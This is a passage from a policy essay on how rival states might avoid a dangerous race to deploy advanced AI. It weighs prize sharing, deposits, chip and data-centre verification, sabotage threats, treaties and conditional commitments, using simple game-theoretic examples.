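If the follower's share is one half or more, nobody wants to go first, because the follower gets at least as much as the leader without paying for the investment. That could delay even a safe system, as in the war of attrition that Dai and colleagues studied. Tan would still err toward a larger share, arguing that the world can recover from a delay but not from ruin.

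### Can a promise to share bind a state?

A *windfall clause* is a promise, made before anyone has succeeded, to share the gains from advanced AI. Tan takes the idea from a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues and treats it as a possible treaty. A company's promise is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can order the company to pay and its government can tax it.

No court can make a powerful state pay, and a winner as dominant as Tan assumes could ignore the treaty. A rival that foresees this will race as if there were no promise. The promise is therefore least credible when the winner would take the most, which is also when it would help most.

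A share that the follower receives in advance would be more convincing. Two countries could run a joint project, so that both had the system as soon as it was ready, or the leader could give the follower access to each new model. Either arrangement would end the leader's lead and put any dangerous model in more hands.

Money may also fail to make up for what the loser fears. In Tan's model, if a country would also lose sovereignty that it values at 12.5 or more when its rival succeeds, no share below one half would remove its reason to go first.

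A country can reduce that fear without relying on anyone's promises by making sure it could survive coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want this to replace an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will keep an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favors resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war.

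In Tan's model, cutting the loss of sovereignty from 12.5 to 5 would raise the preemption trigger from zero to 7.5. Removing the loss altogether would raise the trigger only to 12.5, because the winner would still take the whole prize. Resilience can make a rival less afraid of defeat, but it does little to reduce the incentive to win.

### A deposit against unsafe deployment

A shared loss cancels out of the choice between leading and following, but a cost that only the leader bears would not. Tan proposes that a regulator require a large deposit, $P$, from anyone who wants to deploy AGI. An independent custodian could hold the money, or it could back a catastrophe bond, which pays out when a defined event occurs. If the developer loses the deposit when its system fails, and the follower gets no share of the prize, the preemption trigger becomes

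$$V_{\text{preemption}} = \frac{I + (1-\pi)P}{\pi}$$

This reaches the social trigger when $P = 2D$, which means a deposit of 200 in the main example. A deposit of 50 would still help, raising the trigger from 12.5 to 25. Sharing the prize also reduces the deposit the regulator needs. If the follower received 20% of the prize, a deposit of 100 would be enough.

A deposit of $2D$ moves the "suicide region", where a country deploys at an expected loss, rather than eliminating it as Tan concludes. The deposit also raises the leader's own break-even point from 37.5 to 87.5, so the region now runs from 62.5 to 87.5. Deployment in that range benefits the two countries combined, so the remaining race does less harm.

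The deposit has to be this large only because each country expects the other to deploy. A country that trusts its rival to hold back already takes its own loss of 100 into account, so a deposit of 100 would make it wait until the prize was worth 62.5. With a deposit of 200, it would wait until the prize was worth 87.5, which is longer than is best for the two countries together.

In Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails. The text describes a different rule, under which a developer who deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit even if the system works. Because this loss is certain and the other has only a 20% chance of happening, a deposit of 40 under the second rule would deter as much as a deposit of 200 under the first.

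Only the second rule makes sense for an existential disaster. Nobody would be left to collect the money afterwards, and a developer that would lose everything in the disaster has little reason to worry about losing its deposit too. The regulator must therefore hold the money beforehand and act before any harm occurs. But the required sum grows with $D$, and Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the value of a global catastrophe.

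The deposit is better suited to severe but survivable accidents, such as a power grid failure, than to existential disasters. Tan argues that it would reduce existential risk too, because the same faults could cause either kind of disaster and a developer can't tell in advance which kind a fault would cause. That is plausible if the people who issue certificates can find those faults. A minimum safety standard requires the same ability.

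Governments can impose deposits on companies more easily than on each other. In the two-government example, if a penalty were certain to be enforced, just over 1 would stop a government from moving while its rival waits, but it would take 30 to make waiting the best response to a rival that moves. A state that expected to win everything might willingly pay either penalty.

### What can inspectors check?

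Sharing agreements, deposits and treaties all require someone to notice when a rival breaks the rules. With present methods, inspectors could check some things quite well but others hardly at all.

| What they look for | What they could do now | What would escape them |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Follow each chip from the few factories that make them | Chips that people already own |
| Data centres | Find most sites above about 10 megawatts by satellite | Smaller sites, and some large ones that a state hides |
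| Training runs | Monitor declared sites continuously, and rerun some of the work | Training at hidden sites |
| Internal models | Question staff and test models from inside the company | Secret copies, and whether a company has really deleted a model |
| Ceding control | Ask, and read the official rules | Whether people still make the decisions |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that AI chips are easiest to track when they are produced. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Three companies make the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An agreement could track new chips from the factory onward, or stop production if tracking failed.

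Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If a frontier training run needs up to 100,000 chips, a million would be enough for ten runs.

A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers, which stand out on a fairly small building. One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At a hundredth, the whole site fits into a 12-metre container. These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say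 that a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

This limit matters more each year because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster one. Inspectors might be unable to find a site that small.

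Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could use cameras, power meters and records of network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded, time-stamped fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves the building. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. This would help rivals that don't trust each other's hardware, though Barnett says monitoring tools are still prototypes and need to be made robust enough to withstand an attack by a state.

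Models are harder to inspect than buildings. The best open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training produces many copies. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Two countries that agreed to destroy a dangerous model could both do so and still be unable to prove it to each other.

Nuclear inspectors could check treaty compliance by measuring physical signals. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical signal of whether a system is dangerous, and experts do not yet agree on how to judge danger from a model's inner workings.

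A satellite also cannot show who makes the decisions. An army that has kept people in command may look exactly like one whose officers approve everything the AI system proposes. In November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

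Detection speed also varies. Satellites can spot a large data centre during construction, long before it trains anything, and a network recorder logs traffic as it happens. But someone can copy a model in hours, and an army could remove a human approval step by changing its software. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the speed needed depends on the danger and on how far the rivals trust each other. Detection is most likely to be fast enough when the aim is to slow the development of new systems, and least likely when it is to prevent the final step of ceding control.

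Tan expects good monitoring to have opposite effects at different stages. If it shows that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader can take its time. If it shows that a rival is nearly ready, a country slightly behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system, which Tan calls "breakout". Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize sharing, so that the trailing country has something to lose by rushing.

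### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a remedy that doesn't need a rival's consent. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect other states to sabotage its project. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs, then attack its data centres over the internet, and bomb them only as a last resort.

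This would change the example of two governments in two ways. Suppose that sabotage stops a government's attempt to move with probability $q$, after which both go back to waiting, and that the failed attempt costs the government $c$. Moving ahead of a waiting rival is then a bad idea if

$$q > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a failed attempt means a loss of 10, a 9% chance of sabotage is enough to restore the value of waiting. Sabotage also reduces the fear of being left behind, because a government can respond to a rival's move by attacking the project instead of racing. Leaving aside the risk of war, attacking is better than racing if it succeeds more than about 51% of the time.

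If a country loses nothing by trying and failing, however, the threat of sabotage deters it only when sabotage is certain to work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, arguing that a country that stops voluntarily loses its programme just as surely as one that is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because the rival must spend money protecting its project and has a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

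The most serious objection is that states may not know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that counting chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had developed relatively cheaply. A state could also mistake a rival's new cloud computing service for a superintelligence project and attack it. If each side fears such an attack, it may want to strike first, and states would then race to sabotage each other's projects instead of racing to deploy AI.

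Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their proposal, and that talks, inspections and agreed stages of escalation would reduce them. They add that a threat can work without a precise boundary, just as no country has tested exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response. They do name one step that would justify sabotage, letting AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that step, which is long enough to respond.

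The reply is right that secrecy is dangerous in any race, but it is less convincing about the boundary. Companies are handing over AI research gradually, and METR needed unusually broad access to judge how far this had gone at Anthropic, so a foreign government would probably know less.

The threat may also become less effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides. But it warns that if projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the AI ecosystem more resilient.

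Sabotage is also aimed at large projects that build new systems, so it would do little to stop a government from ceding control to a system it already has.

### Giving up the right to decide alone

A treaty could make deployment a joint decision. In the example, two governments that had to act together would both wait.

Barnett describes the main elements of a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. Countries would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Each country would inspect the others. People could keep using existing AI systems unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

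The proposed limits vary widely. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, while two other proposals set the limit at $10^{27}$, a thousand times higher. A lower limit is safer but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

The treaty also works best before anyone has built a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch everyone who could run it. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a more dangerous one. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so some current models may meet this definition or come close.

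A major objection is that states would refuse the inspections. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way and run on the same equipment, so inspectors could not check either without seeing a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies adopt standards that make military systems easy to recognise, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

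Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Leaders might do so again if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Diplomacy has started with smaller steps. Besides setting up the hotline for AI incidents, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

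A treaty can also expire. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, ended in February 2026. If two rivals knew when an AI treaty would end, each would have a reason to prepare to act at that moment, and to break the treaty slightly earlier if it expected the other to do the same.

Barnett's broader argument is about option value. Governments may one day want to restrain AI, and they are losing the ability to do so. They could still reverse a refusal to allow inspections, but not the discovery of better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. Nobody knows when it will become too late to act. Tracking chips, keeping production concentrated and developing monitoring tools would cost relatively little today, and governments could drop these measures if they proved unnecessary. The reasons for waiting before an irreversible step therefore also support taking these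 reversible steps soon.

### Promises that depend on the rival

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to hold back for as long as a rival does. It needs no common authority, and it removes the worst outcome for a careful government, which is to keep waiting while its rival goes ahead. For example, a parliament could pass a law restricting AI that takes effect only once the other country has enacted an equivalent one, so neither would have to go first.

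But a government can break its promise to wait, or claim that the other side broke its promise first. The rival's promise to respond is useless if it finds out only after the AI system is in charge. Companies have the further problem that their governments could order them to break their promises.

Holding back in small steps reduces this risk. If the two governments in the example could hold back in ten equal stages and check on each other after each, a government that was betrayed would lose about 3 instead of 30 before it could respond. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they published comparable figures on their models within days of each other. This approach suits AI development, which consists of many steps, but it can't protect against a sudden decision to cede control.

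### The case against waiting together

If a trustworthy system could cure diseases, some people would die while governments waited, so Tan is wrong to treat the losses from delay as fully recoverable. But the alternative to waiting together is usually a race, in which each government in the example expects −2. Waiting would be better than that even if the delay destroyed the entire benefit. Once the system is more than about 94% likely to be trustworthy, though, both governments would do better by going ahead immediately. An agreement to wait therefore needs a way to end, and it can let people use existing systems in the meantime.

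Sarah Kreps argues that delay can itself be dangerous. She thinks the greatest risk of war comes from a long period in which countries are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument supports openness more clearly than speed, and inspections would provide openness without a race.

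Coordination could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Vaynman and Volpe propose a group of states and companies that they call an "AI cartel", and expect companies to join partly because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut others out of valuable markets. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, which would strengthen those companies. Large deposits would also favour rich developers, but prize sharing differs because it takes the most from whoever wins.

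A related worry is that the inspectors would have too much power. Barnett's plan could involve regular interviews with AI researchers, and chips that stop working unless their location is verified. Whoever ran such a system could use it against political opponents or smaller countries. This danger is real, but a race that one state wins could concentrate power even more. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would help, but any one of them could then block a shutdown to protect a country that was cheating.

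Finally, some rivals will stay outside any agreement. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure could deal with a few such states, as long as they don't have many chips. Even an agreement with gaps can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a chance $u$ that an outsider cedes control to AI during the waiting period and takes the whole prize, with the same risk to everyone. Two governments that wait then expect $27 - 59u$ each, which is better than the −2 from racing each other unless $u$ is above about 49%.

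Outsiders make the agreement harder to keep. With a 10% chance that an outsider moves, the penalty needed to stop one member from breaking away while the other waits rises from 1 to about 7. To keep the agreement, members would need larger shares, bigger deposits or more trust in each other.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize sharing | The first mover's prize | A follower's share of up to a half, preferably handed over in advance | The winner becomes strong enough to break its promise |
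| Resilience | The loss from coming second | Investment that a country can make alone | The prize for winning is still large |
| Deposits | The private cost of a failed or uncertified deployment | A custodian, and reliable safety certificates | The possible loss is larger than anyone can post |
| Verification | The speed of detection | Access to chips and data centres while training still needs large sites | Small or hidden sites, copied models, and decisions that nobody outside can observe |
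| Threat of sabotage | The rival's ability to move | Good intelligence and projects that remain vulnerable | False alarms, well-protected projects, or systems already in use |
| Treaty | The right to decide alone | Mutual inspections and penalties, before dangerous models exist | States refuse inspections, the treaty expires, or too many rivals stay outside |
| Conditional commitment | What each expects if it holds back | Small steps that rivals can see and match | One sudden step decides the outcome |
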